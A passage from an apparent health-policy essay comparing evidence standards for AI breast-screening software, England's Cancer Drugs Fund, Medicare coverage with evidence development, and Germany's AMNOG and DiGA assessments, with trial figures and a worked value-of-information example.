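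A rival study, led by a researcher named Gromet, found that the software raised sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to a 2008 report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Gromet argued for the software as an alternative to a second radiologist. European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, but most American practices could not afford a second one, and the software seemed to offer comparable benefit at lower cost. A British randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested that idea in 31,057 women by comparing one reader who used the software with two who did not. The comparison was sensible for Britain, but it could not show whether American radiologists who already read alone should use the software.

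Medicare could not drop the fee after a bad study, because Congress had mandated the coverage. In a 2015 commentary carried by MDedge, Fenton urged Congress to repeal the mandate and argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they work in practice and justify their cost. NICE applies a similar purchasing rule. Such a rule would have been easy to apply in 2001, when hardly anyone used the software and a trial could readily have found a control group.

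### How MASAI used the software

Sweden ran the trial first. The software was also much newer. It was trained on examples, and its output determined how many people looked at each scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Women in the control group got the usual European double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

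In the other group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

The radiologists saw the score from the start, because the researchers wanted it to make them less inclined to recall women with low scores and more careful with those with high scores. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to switch on these marks only after reading the images themselves. The software was set to flag the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false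 alarm.

Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

### The non-inferiority result

More cancers found is not automatically good news, because some tumours would never have caused any trouble and treating them does harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to detect them. A screening method that misses dangerous tumours should produce more of these. (They still only stand in for deaths, and surrogate measures like this are a familiar problem in drug funding too.)

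MASAI was a non-inferiority trial in which the researchers had to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which they calculated would take about 100,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.

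The upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, is inside the 20% margin, so the trial narrowly succeeded. With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data. The result also doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no difference. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether a health service should tolerate that possibility in return for 44% fewer readings depends on what it would do with the radiologists' time.

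Sensitivity improved significantly. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the sensitivities are 338 ÷ 420 and 262 ÷ 355.

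The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, although randomisation should have made the groups nearly alike. Some of the difference may be chance, some is probably early diagnosis of tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some may be tumours that would never have caused harm. If the only difference had been that 11 interval cancers were found at screening instead, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%. It is fairly reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive tumour. If early diagnosis is the main explanation, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in the next round of screening.

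### What MASAI says about autonomy

MASAI tested limited autonomy. The software assigned most women's mammograms to one reader instead of two, without human approval. But a radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to recall the woman, so the trial can't show that AI reading alone would do as well.

The radiologists dismissed many of the software's alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans the software placed in its riskiest group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. If the software had recalled everyone it scored 10, about 3,800 women would have come back for tests instead of 1,110. A supplier could set a stricter threshold for an autonomous version, but that would be a different system with its own rate of missed cancers.

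MASAI also cannot isolate the effect of removing the second reader, because the trial gave radiologists the software and removed most of the second readings at the same time. A third group, with two radiologists and the same software, would have shown whether the second reader still found anything. Hernström and colleagues discuss a Spanish study of 11,998 women that used AI while keeping both readers. On ordinary mammograms, the detection rate rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, which they describe as similar to the increase in MASAI for women of the same age. This suggests that the second reader adds little when radiologists have the software, though the Spanish study used historical controls and its programme recalled about three times as many women.

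The missing group may not matter much to a health service that already pays for double reading. Such a service can buy the combination that MASAI tested, which did no worse on interval cancers and needed far fewer readings. Hernström and colleagues note that its cost-effectiveness depends on the software's price, and economic analyses of the trial were still under way when they published.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

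"AI alone" can mean quite different things in different studies. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, published in 2023, compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's non-inferiority test. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". However, scans that the software flagged went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, so the software could clear a woman by itself but could not recall her, as in Singapore's mixed system for eye screening.

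The human standard also depends on whether the software is compared with one radiologist or with the full screening process. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* applied a commercial system to 257,671 old mammograms from southern Denmark and compared the software on its own with the first of the two radiologists. That radiologist had caught 63.7% of cancers. The full process of double reading, with disagreements settled afterwards, had caught 73.9%. Software as good as the first radiologist could therefore catch a share of cancers about ten percentage points lower than the screening Danish women get.

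The most direct test of letting AI clear scans alone is a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital and summarised by France's Institut National du Cancer. It used Transpara, the same software as MASAI. According to the trial's registry entry, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, only scans that scored above 7 were to go to two radiologists, who read them with the software's help. The rest counted as normal without a human reading them. Every woman's scan also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women.

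The AI method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the method found 15% more cancers and recalled almost 15% more women, and that two-thirds of the scans needed no radiologist.

The increase in cancers found is little evidence for the autonomous step, because clearing a scan unread cannot find a cancer that a radiologist would have missed. The gain must come from the remaining third of scans, which two radiologists read with AI support, and a programme could use that support while still having somebody look at the low-risk scans. Autonomy's contribution is to save labour. Ordinary double reading of 1,000 scans takes about 2,000 readings, while MASAI's method would take roughly 1,100 and Córdoba's roughly 700. The autonomous step thus saves about 400 readings per 1,000 women over the next best option,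 but it misses any cancers that a single radiologist would have found among the unread scans. No trial has yet compared MASAI's method directly with Córdoba's.

Each woman in the Córdoba trial had both kinds of reading, so the standard readers could catch a cancer that the software had cleared. This protected the women, but it means that the trial, unlike MASAI, can't show how many interval cancers would follow if the software were used without that backup. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, warn that programmes would need additional quality checks if a significant proportion of scans were not reviewed by a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence does not support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists,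 but it covers literature only up to 2025 and so includes neither the Córdoba trial nor MASAI's final results.

### Denmark and the ethics of an AI reader

Some people would object to an autonomous reader whatever the trials showed. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, combine the usual objections into what they call the Non-Autonomous AI Principle. It holds that AI should respect the autonomy of patients and doctors, that clinicians should be able to monitor and challenge its output, and that it should never have final authority over a clinical decision. They say much of the literature applies these conditions even to software that is more accurate than doctors.

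Jensen and Bjerring's counterexample is Danish breast screening. In the Capital Region, software replaces the first of two readers when it classifies a mammogram as low-risk. The second reader is still a radiologist, who reads the mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the two disagree, the case goes to a consensus conference, as it would with two human readers. The radiologist cannot question or set aside the software's assessment of a particular woman, and Jensen and Bjerring argue that this strains all three parts of the principle. Yet Danish health authorities promote the practice, and it has become common.

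Jensen and Bjerring offer two explanations: Denmark's shortage of radiologists and women's fear while they wait for results. They put more weight on fear, because other parts of the Danish health service are also short of staff but have not brought in similar systems. Women waiting for a result may wonder whether they have cancer, and faster reading shortens the wait. Screening also involves almost no conversation with a doctor, so there is less of a relationship for software to disturb. They contrast this with the prevention of sudden cardiac death, where patients want a doctor to take responsibility for decisions such as whether to implant a device.

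The argument is useful against a blanket ban but weaker as evidence that autonomous reading is acceptable. Jensen and Bjerring say that it is considered ethically acceptable in clinical practice, and they infer this from policy documents, press reports and hospitals' use of the system, not from interviews with radiologists. Routine use proves little about merit, as American radiologists had shown by using computer-aided detection on 83% of mammograms. Better evidence comes from the Danish screening programme. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, the programme's detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third.

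The Danish system is also less autonomous than Córdoba's, since a radiologist reads every mammogram. It may provide a better check than a radiologist who sees the software's score first, because a reader who doesn't know the score can't simply agree with it. A trial could measure the fear of waiting if researchers recorded how long women wait for their results under each method and how anxious they are in the meantime, including women called back to the hospital because of a false alarm.

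## England's Cancer Drugs Fund: paying before the evidence is in

Health services that wanted to use MASAI's software before 2026 had to decide without the trial's main result.

A health service in this position can adopt the technology, reject it, pay for it only for patients who take part in a study ("only in research"), or pay for it generally while a study goes on ("approval with research"). In *Informing a decision framework*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) drew up principles to help NICE decide when to use the last two options. The decision depends largely on whether the necessary study can still be done once the technology is in general use. *A rational framework for decision making* (2002) had already separated the question of whether to adopt a technology on existing evidence from that of whether to demand more research. An autonomous system can therefore be the better choice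 on current evidence and still need a trial.

### The value of finding out

Suppose an autonomous system has a 60% chance of doing better than the supervised version, with a net benefit of £40 per patient. There is a 40% chance that it does worse, with a loss of £50. On average, adopting it gains

(0.6 × £40) − (0.4 × £50) = £4 per patient.

If the hospital could learn the truth first, it would adopt the system only in the good case and keep the supervised version in the bad one. The average gain would then be

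(0.6 × £40) + (0.4 × £0) = £24 per patient.

The £20 difference is the value of perfect information per patient. For 100,000 patients, it comes to £2 million, which is the most anyone should pay for a study to guide that one decision. A real study is worth less because it leaves some doubt.

Now suppose that equal numbers of patients arrive each year for five years, and a study reveals the truth at the end of the first. The table shows the average gain per group of five patients, one from each year.

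| Policy | Year 1 | Each later year | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject for good | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Adopt for good | £4 | £4 | £20 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | £0 | £24 | £96 |
| Adopt during the study, stop if the system is worse | £4 | £24 | £100 |

Adopting during the study comes out best, but it beats waiting only by the £4 gained in the first year. If the chance of the good outcome were below about 56%, the first year's use would lose money on average and waiting would be better. Adopting permanently does far worse than waiting, even though the system looked worth adopting at the start.

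These calculations assume that the study is free, takes exactly a year and gives a conclusive answer, that neither version changes, and that later benefits count as much as early ones. Most importantly, they assume that somebody does the study and that hospitals stop using the system if it proves worse. If either of these last two assumptions fails, the service gets only the £20 from adopting permanently. Adopting first is therefore better than waiting only if there is more than a 95% chance that both hold, assuming the study would happen if the service waited.

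Stopping may also cost money. A hospital that has let its human readers go would have to recruit and train new ones. It would face that bill in the 40% of cases where the system turns out worse, so a bill of more than £10 per annual patient place would wipe out the £4 lead. The hospital would also lose the money it spent installing the system. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and Longworth, 2011) includes such costs in the approval decision.

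### The first Fund, 2010 to 2016

England tried, on a large scale, adopting drugs before their benefit was proven. In July 2010, a report by the government's clinical director for cancer found that the UK used recently launched cancer drugs at about 45% of the average rate in 13 similar countries. Charities were campaigning for better access, and the press regularly took up individual patients' cases. That October, the government began paying for cancer drugs that the NHS did not routinely provide. The Cancer Drugs Fund was a stopgap, due to close in March 2014 once ministers had a new system for pricing drugs. Ministers never introduced that system, and the Fund is still running.

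The Fund's annual spending rose from £108 million in 2011–12 to £416 million in 2014–15, 48% over that year's budget, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015). To help cover the excess, NHS England put off some planned spending on primary care. The Fund paid for drugs that NICE had not yet appraised and for drugs that NICE had turned down, so a company could still sell a drug to the NHS after NICE rejected it. The rejected drugs accounted for 51% of the Fund's patients between April 2013 and March 2015.

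The Department of Health recognised from the start that it needed to know how the drugs performed in ordinary practice, and it planned to collect the data from April 2012. But hospitals did not have to submit any until April 2014, and in 2014–15, 93% of the records still had no summary of the patient's outcome. The national dataset could not distinguish patients whose drugs the Fund had paid for from other chemotherapy patients. By March 2015, the Fund had spent £968 million and approved drugs for more than 74,000 people, and nobody could tell how long those people had lived as a result.

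The auditors had to rely on an academic estimate. If the drugs extended life by three months on average, the Fund gained about 3,000 QALYs in 2013–14, and the same money could have gained up to five times as many elsewhere in the NHS. The Fund spent £231 million that year, or about £77,000 per QALY on this estimate.

Three months was a reasonable guess for the drugs that did extend life. *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the 47 uses of 29 drugs that the Fund covered in January 2015. Trials had shown a statistically significant gain in survival for 18 of those uses, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Of all 47 uses, nine met the European cancer specialists' standard for a worthwhile benefit, and 23 met the American one. Some of the 29 uses without a proven survival gain may well have extended life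 too, since cancer trials often let patients in the control group switch to the new drug, which makes a gain harder to detect. But the Fund's own data should have reduced that sort of uncertainty.

### Surrogate endpoints

Drugs can reach the market without evidence on survival because regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. In cancer, this is usually tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the disease gets worse. Trials can often measure these long before they can measure survival, but a drug can slow a tumour's growth for a while without helping the patient live longer.

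Slides from the European health-policy conference EHFG summarise the evidence for 68 uses of cancer drugs that the European regulator approved between 2009 and 2013. For 57% of these uses, there was no evidence at approval that the drug extended life or improved quality of life. After a median of five years on the market, there was evidence of at least one of these benefits for 35 of the 68 uses, but the benefit of the other 33 was still uncertain.

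In the United States, the FDA's accelerated approval pathway lets companies sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint while they confirm its benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that 178,708 Medicare patients received cancer drugs through this pathway. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that later won regular approval, while 30,374 (17%) took one for a use later withdrawn. Regular approval does not always require proof of longer survival, so the 80% overstates how often early access benefited patients.

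For screening software, accuracy is the equivalent of tumour shrinkage.

### Taking drugs off the list

From the beginning, the old Fund had the power to drop drugs, but it first used that power to control costs in March 2015, more than four years after it started. NHS England had announced in January that it would remove 25 of the 85 uses on its list. Companies appealed, and doctors submitted more applications for some of the drugs before the deadline. NHS England eventually removed 19 uses, but patients already taking the drugs could stay on them. By September, it was proposing to remove another 23.

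Aggarwal and colleagues looked at 18 uses of the four drugs that accounted for most applications to the Fund. NHS England delisted 13 of these uses for insufficient evidence of benefit, although the data on them had not changed since the Fund first accepted them. This matters for any plan to adopt first and stop later, because the reason for stopping was available from the start and NHS England acted on it only after the Fund overspent.

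The organisations that paid for the drugs were also more willing to consider cost than those that had something to lose. When NHS England consulted on scoring drugs by cost as well as effectiveness, 80 of 107 NHS organisations agreed, compared with 14 of 48 drug companies and cancer charities.

### Managed access

The 2016 reform was meant to make the Fund a proper form of approval with research. NICE now appraises every new cancer drug. If the evidence is too uncertain for a decision, NICE can recommend temporary funding under a managed access agreement, which includes a plan for collecting the missing data. The original aim was to have the data within two years and then appraise the drug again.

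Only 53 of the 234 uses that the Fund had paid for by late 2022 had been in managed access, according to NHS England's *Impact of the Cancer Drugs Fund (CDF) in improving cancer survival* (2022). The Fund also pays early for drugs that NICE has provisionally recommended. In those cases, it is not waiting for further evidence.

NICE has extended conditional recommendations to AI. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* describes how, in November 2025, it conditionally recommended six tools that alert doctors to possible polyps during a colonoscopy. NICE has also conditionally recommended autonomous software that assesses suspected skin cancer. Germany lists health apps for a trial period on similar terms.

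The evidence can come from clinical trials that are still running or from the NHS's own records of cancer treatment. Using the records was new, and it started poorly. By August 2018, 19 licensed drugs had entered the new scheme, each with a data collection plan that promised an analysis of NHS records. Macdonald and Goldacre, in *Does The Reformed Cancer Drug Fund Generate Evidence On Effectiveness?*, could not find a protocol for any of these analyses. In response to their freedom of information requests, officials said they would write each protocol after collecting the data. Researchers normally write the protocol first, because writing it later leaves room to choose a method that suits the result. Two of the drugs had already come up for a second appraisal, and one of them had passed without any mention of the promised analysis.

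Seven years later, NICE's own staff found that committees still rarely used the records in their cost-effectiveness calculations. Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*, report what happened when analysts went back and used them for 11 appraisals. Patients in ordinary practice typically died sooner than patients in the trials, and they often spent less time on the drug as well. Where the two effects offset each other, the cost per QALY hardly moved. In five appraisals it rose by at least 20%, and in one of these it almost tripled. Claire and colleagues judge that the figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11. (The analysts mostly chose drugs whose results in practice seemed to differ from the trials, so the share among all drugs is likely to be lower.)

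The records also covered only patients on the new drug. To estimate how the same patients would have done on the old treatment, the analysts had to assume that the relative benefit seen in the trial still held, an assumption a sceptic would want to test. A hospital that switched on an autonomous system and carefully logged its errors would have the same difficulty, because the log would not show the errors a supervised version would have made with the same patients.

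### How often use stopped

By June 2024, 33 treatments had completed managed access, and NICE had recommended 29 of them for routine use, according to *NICE Cancer Drug Fund Exits* (Vidisheva, van Hees and Thurgar, 2024). In two of the four refusals, the company had failed to submit evidence. In a later, overlapping group from February 2022 to March 2025, NICE recommended 23 of 24 treatments. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa) reports that five of those 23 recommendations were narrower. Patients already taking a rejected drug can stay on it, according to *Cancer: Medical Treatments* (Merron, 2026), a ministerial answer to the House of Lords.

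If each of these treatments had had a 60% chance of success, like the invented system, about 13 of the 33 should have failed. Either their chances were much better than that, or some poor treatments passed.

Some evidence supports the kinder explanation. NICE admits only promising drugs to managed access, and the early forecasts seem to have held up. Simmons, Lilley and Lee (2022), in *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund*, found that the estimated gain in length of life was 12% higher when drugs left the Fund than when they entered. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found similar estimates at both points, though these were the companies' own figures.

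However, NICE often recommended drugs while important questions were still open. Okediji, Austin and colleagues, most of them NICE staff, chose 12 drugs at random for *Does participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund resolve uncertainty* and listed the 30 uncertainties named in their managed access agreements. By the second appraisal, 11 were resolved, five were partly resolved and 14 were unresolved. These are preliminary results from a small sample. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that only five of their 24 drugs had no substantial uncertainty left.

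A committee can reasonably approve a drug despite uncertainty if the drug looks like good value on average. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, a study of 29 cancer appraisals from 2014 to 2016, concluded that NICE's decisions followed the expected cost per QALY and were not driven by uncertainty. But if expected value determines both the initial decision and the later review, and the evidence collected in between rarely changes it, then the fund has mainly given patients early access to drugs. Patients may be glad of that, although it isn't what people would expect from research.

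The process was also slow. Simmons and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 2.7 years in the Fund, compared with the 1.8 years planned for collecting data. In the later group, the median time from entry to routine funding was 43.6 months.

In the invented example, if the study takes four years to produce an answer instead of one, adopting during the study yields £40 per annual patient place and waiting yields only £24. A slow study therefore seems to strengthen the case for adopting first, but only if it would be equally slow either way. A company that can't sell its product until there is an answer has a strong incentive to finish the study quickly. If waiting produced an answer in one year and adopting first produced it in four, waiting would yield £96 and adopting first £40.

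### Medicare's coverage with evidence development

Medicare in the United States has a similar policy, called coverage with evidence development. It pays for some treatments only if patients join a study or registry. The policy grew out of experience with an operation for emphysema that removes damaged lung tissue. Surgeons took up the operation quickly in the 1990s, and Medicare then restricted payment to patients in a randomised trial. The trial enrolled 1,218 people, and its results came out in 2003. On average, surgery did not lengthen life, but the researchers identified one group of patients who lived longer after it and another at high risk of dying from it.

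Medicare's coverage of implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, is an example of the weaker form of the policy. From 2005, Medicare paid for them as a preventive measure if hospitals entered the patients in a national registry, a requirement that lasted until 2018. Researchers could use the registry to describe complications, but because it included only people who had received a defibrillator, they couldn't determine from it how the same people would have fared without one.

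The lung trial produced a clear answer because Medicare paid for the operation only for patients in the trial. This was hard on patients who wanted the operation but could not or would not enrol. A registry is much easier on patients and doctors, but it is the wrong way to find out whether an autonomous system does better than a supervised one.

### The net effect of NICE's approvals

Even a drug that works can reduce the nation's health if the NHS pays too much for it. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, tried to add up the health effects of 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They took the extra QALYs and cost per patient from NICE's documents and estimated the number of patients from sales data. The drugs produced 3.75 million QALYs for about 20 million patients, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion.

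They then asked what the money would have achieved elsewhere in the NHS. The Department of Health estimates that the NHS produces one QALY for every £15,000 it spends on existing services. At that rate, £75.1 billion would have produced 5 million QALYs, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million. Cancer drugs alone accounted for a loss of 0.87 million. In 2010, NICE accepted trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY, which means that other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one gained.

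The result depends heavily on the estimate that the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, the bottom of NICE's range at the time. If the NHS needed £20,000 to produce a QALY elsewhere, the net effect would be roughly zero, and at £30,000 it would be a gain of 1.25 million QALYs. Naci and colleagues defend the £15,000 figure as the best estimate from research on NHS spending and health, and say that NICE's range never had an empirical basis. Their figure probably does have more evidence behind it, but it is an average for the whole service, and Naci told Euronews (2024) that the researchers had not linked the lost QALYs to any specific care.

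That helps to explain why the losses attract so little attention. Patients who gained from a cancer drug know who they are, and some appear in newspapers, but those who lost had a later or shorter appointment that no one, including them, can trace to a drug.

The drug industry's association, the ABPI, replied in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that companies pay back NHS spending on branded medicines above an agreed rate of growth. Naci and colleagues left these rebates out but argue that they were too low in this period to matter much. NICE also refused to release some of the figures it had blacked out in its documents, so the researchers had to fill the gaps from other sources. NICE's models often assume long-term benefits that nobody has yet observed, especially for cancer drugs. If those benefits don't appear, the true loss would be larger.

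One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that political pressure on the threshold nearly always pushes it the wrong way. A year later, the government raised the threshold, and NICE expects the new range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year.

### The complaint about delay

Drug companies have the opposite complaint, that assessment keeps patients waiting. Their trade body, the ABPI, points out that England fell from first to ninth in Europe for the availability of new medicines in under ten years. Someone with advanced cancer can die during a delay of a few months. The Fund's early payments bring new cancer drugs to patients an average of six months sooner, according to National Health Executive's *Cancer Drugs Fund*. NICE and the UK drug regulator now try to publish their decisions on the same day, which they expect to save three to six months.

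Whether funding a drug sooner improves health overall depends on its price. Naci and colleagues assume that other patients lose one QALY for every £15,000 the NHS spends on new drugs. On that figure, a new drug against infections, at the median cost of £6,478 per QALY, takes less than half a QALY from other patients for each one it produces. A cancer drug, at the median of £30,000, takes two. Delaying the infection drug therefore does harm, while delaying the cancer drug hurts the patients waiting for it but, if the £15,000 figure is right, helps others more. By Naci and colleagues' estimate, 69% of the 339 appraisals they studied led to a net loss of health, as with the cancer drug.

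Labour-saving autonomous software could be different because its main attraction is often that it saves money, while only 40 of the 339 appraisals concerned drugs that saved the NHS money. If an autonomous system is as good as the supervised version and cheaper, each month of waiting for proof means spending money on wages that could have paid for other patients' care.

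## Germany's added-benefit test for drugs and health apps

For drugs, Germany avoids most of that wait. A newly licensed drug goes on sale immediately, and officials compare it with existing treatment while patients are taking it. The result mainly affects what the company can charge. This has been the law since 2011, when an act known as AMNOG took effect. It is one of the closest legal models for comparative justification, although it allows use to begin before officials have judged how the drug compares.

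### From licence to price

The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides what Germany's public health insurance covers for 75 million people (G-BA, 2025). For each new drug, it chooses a comparator, normally the standard treatment, and the company submits a dossier of evidence comparing the two. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) usually assesses the dossier and proposes a grade for the drug's added benefit, but the G-BA makes the decision. The assessment takes six months, according to *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025).

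The G-BA can grade a drug's added benefit as major, considerable, minor or non-quantifiable, or find that the company has not proved any. It also has a grade for drugs that do worse than the comparator, but very rarely uses it. The outcomes it considers are survival, illness, quality of life and side effects.

*AMNOG in 10 Zahlen* (2025), from the drug industry's association, vfa, explains that the company then negotiates a price with the GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of public health insurers, based on the grade. The new price applies from the seventh month. A drug with a good grade can cost more than its comparator, while one with no proven added benefit generally can't, though doctors can still prescribe it and insurers still pay for it. A company that finds the price too low can withdraw its drug from Germany, and a few have. Patients can therefore lose access to a drug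 that hasn't been banned.

### How often drugs fail

Three IQWiG researchers, Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, analysed the first 216 assessments, from 2011 to 2017, in *New drugs* (2019). Scientific American reported that the added benefit was major or considerable in 25% of them and minor or non-quantifiable in 16%, while in 58% the company had not proved any. Of the 89 drugs with some added benefit, 37 had it for only some of the patients they were licensed for, according to Fierce Pharma's *True innovation or just later to market*.

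The failure rate has since risen. *FIFTEEN YEARS OF GERMAN HTA (AMNOG)*, by Tomeczkowski, Müller and colleagues, covers all assessments up to July 2026. It reports that about 53% of those up to 2019 found no added benefit, compared with 64% of those since. Most of these researchers work for drug companies or the industry's association.

The association's own fact sheet, vfa's *AMNOG*, gives a more favorable figure, with 57% of the 464 drugs assessed between 2011 and 2024 showing an added benefit. This figure counts drugs, many of which were assessed more than once, for different diseases or patient groups. A drug that showed an added benefit in only one of three assessments would presumably count as a success.

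### No proof of benefit, or proof of no benefit

For most of the other 43%, nobody knows whether they are as good as the comparator, although the fact sheet describes them that way. IQWiG's *Early benefit assessment reveals weaknesses in the development of new drugs* (2019) gives three reasons for a finding of "not proven". Often, no study compares the drug with standard treatment. In other cases, the control group received an unsuitable treatment, such as one not approved for those patients. In a smaller number of cases, a suitable study found no clear advantage or disadvantage.

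Only a study of the last kind provides much evidence about whether the two treatments are equally good, and only if it is large enough. Without one, the new drug might be better, equal or worse. Under AMNOG, all of these drugs get the same verdict. That is reasonable for deciding whether insurers should pay extra, because they have no grounds to do so in any of these cases, but a patient choosing between the two treatments learns almost nothing from the verdict.

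### The dispute over comparators

The outcome of an assessment depends heavily on which treatment the G-BA chooses as the comparator. Tomeczkowski and colleagues found no added benefit in 66% of assessments against an active treatment, compared with 39% against supportive care or watchful waiting. This difference is unsurprising, since a drug that works at all should do better than watchful waiting.

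Companies have a fairer complaint about comparators that are hard to test against. The G-BA sometimes names several treatments joined by "or", and the company can pick one. In other cases it asks for individualised therapy, in which doctors choose from several treatments for each patient, so a trial has to offer that choice. The share of assessments with this kind of comparator rose from 2% to 16%. The G-BA accepted the evidence and found the effect insufficient in only 14% of these assessments, compared with 36% for the "or" type. Tomeczkowski and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because companies could not produce the evidence or the G-BA would not accept it. They want companies and the G-BA to agree early on the comparator and on what evidence is feasible.

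That seems right, since a company that learns of the comparator after its trial has finished can do little about it. But that doesn't mean the company should choose the comparator, because individualised therapy, though it may be awkward to test against, is what many patients would otherwise get.

Companies do not have to prove that a drug for a rare disease has an added benefit. German law treats the drug's licence as proof, and the G-BA judges only how large the benefit is. Once the drug's annual sales through public insurance pass €30 million, the exemption ends and the company has to submit a full comparison. The usual justification for the exemption is that there are too few patients for large trials. AI suppliers could rarely make this argument about autonomy in a common task, because suitable cases arise every day.

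### Health apps on trial

Germany went further with health apps and let payment begin before the maker had proved any benefit. Under a 2019 law, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe certain apps and web programmes, called DiGA, at the insurers' expense. Patients use them to treat or monitor conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity. The drug and device regulator, BfArM, has three months to decide on each application.

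The maker has to show a "positive healthcare effect", which can be a medical benefit or an improvement in care, such as easier access. If the proof isn't ready, BfArM can list a low-risk app provisionally for 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension, while the maker completes its study. Apps in a higher risk class became eligible in 2024, but their makers have to prove the effect before the apps are listed.

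By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026):

| Route | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later made permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |

Of the 50 completed trials, 34 (68%) led to a permanent listing, although BfArM narrowed the permitted use for one in five of those apps. The makers' association cites the same figure in *DiGA-Report 2025* (Meskendahl and Bachmann, 2026) as evidence of how much the trial year matters. Removal is at least a real possibility in Germany, which it hardly was in England's Cancer Drugs Fund.

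However, removal doesn't show that an app is useless. Sippli and colleagues report that of the 11 apps removed by June 2025, six had failed to provide evidence of a benefit, one maker could not complete its study, and four makers had requested removal.

### What the app trials compared

Sippli and colleagues examined the 23 published studies behind 21 permanently listed apps. All the studies were randomised and reported significant benefits, but they found a high risk of bias in how the outcome was measured in 21 of the studies, and from missing data in 15. Participants usually knew whether they had the app, and they rated their own symptoms. On average, 21.7% of participants with the app dropped out, compared with 11.8% of the control group. If the app had not helped most of those who left, the results overstate its benefit.

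The makers also chose their own comparators, which AMNOG does not allow. Most control groups got their usual care and a place on a waiting list for the app. People who know they are waiting for a treatment may rate their health as worse. In *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)*, Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which only six of 39 trials had an active control group. They suggest some trials could use a placebo app, so participants don't know which group they are in.

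One of the 23 trials came close to testing autonomy. It randomised 401 people with depression to an online course called Selfapy with weekly telephone calls from psychotherapists, the same course without calls, or a control group that received mindfulness exercises by email. Symptoms improved more than in the control group, by 1.63 standard deviations with the calls and 1.47 without. With about 150 people in each course group, chance could easily explain that gap, but a real gap twice as large would also fit the data. The calls may also have reduced dropout, which was 12.5% with them and 22.6% without.

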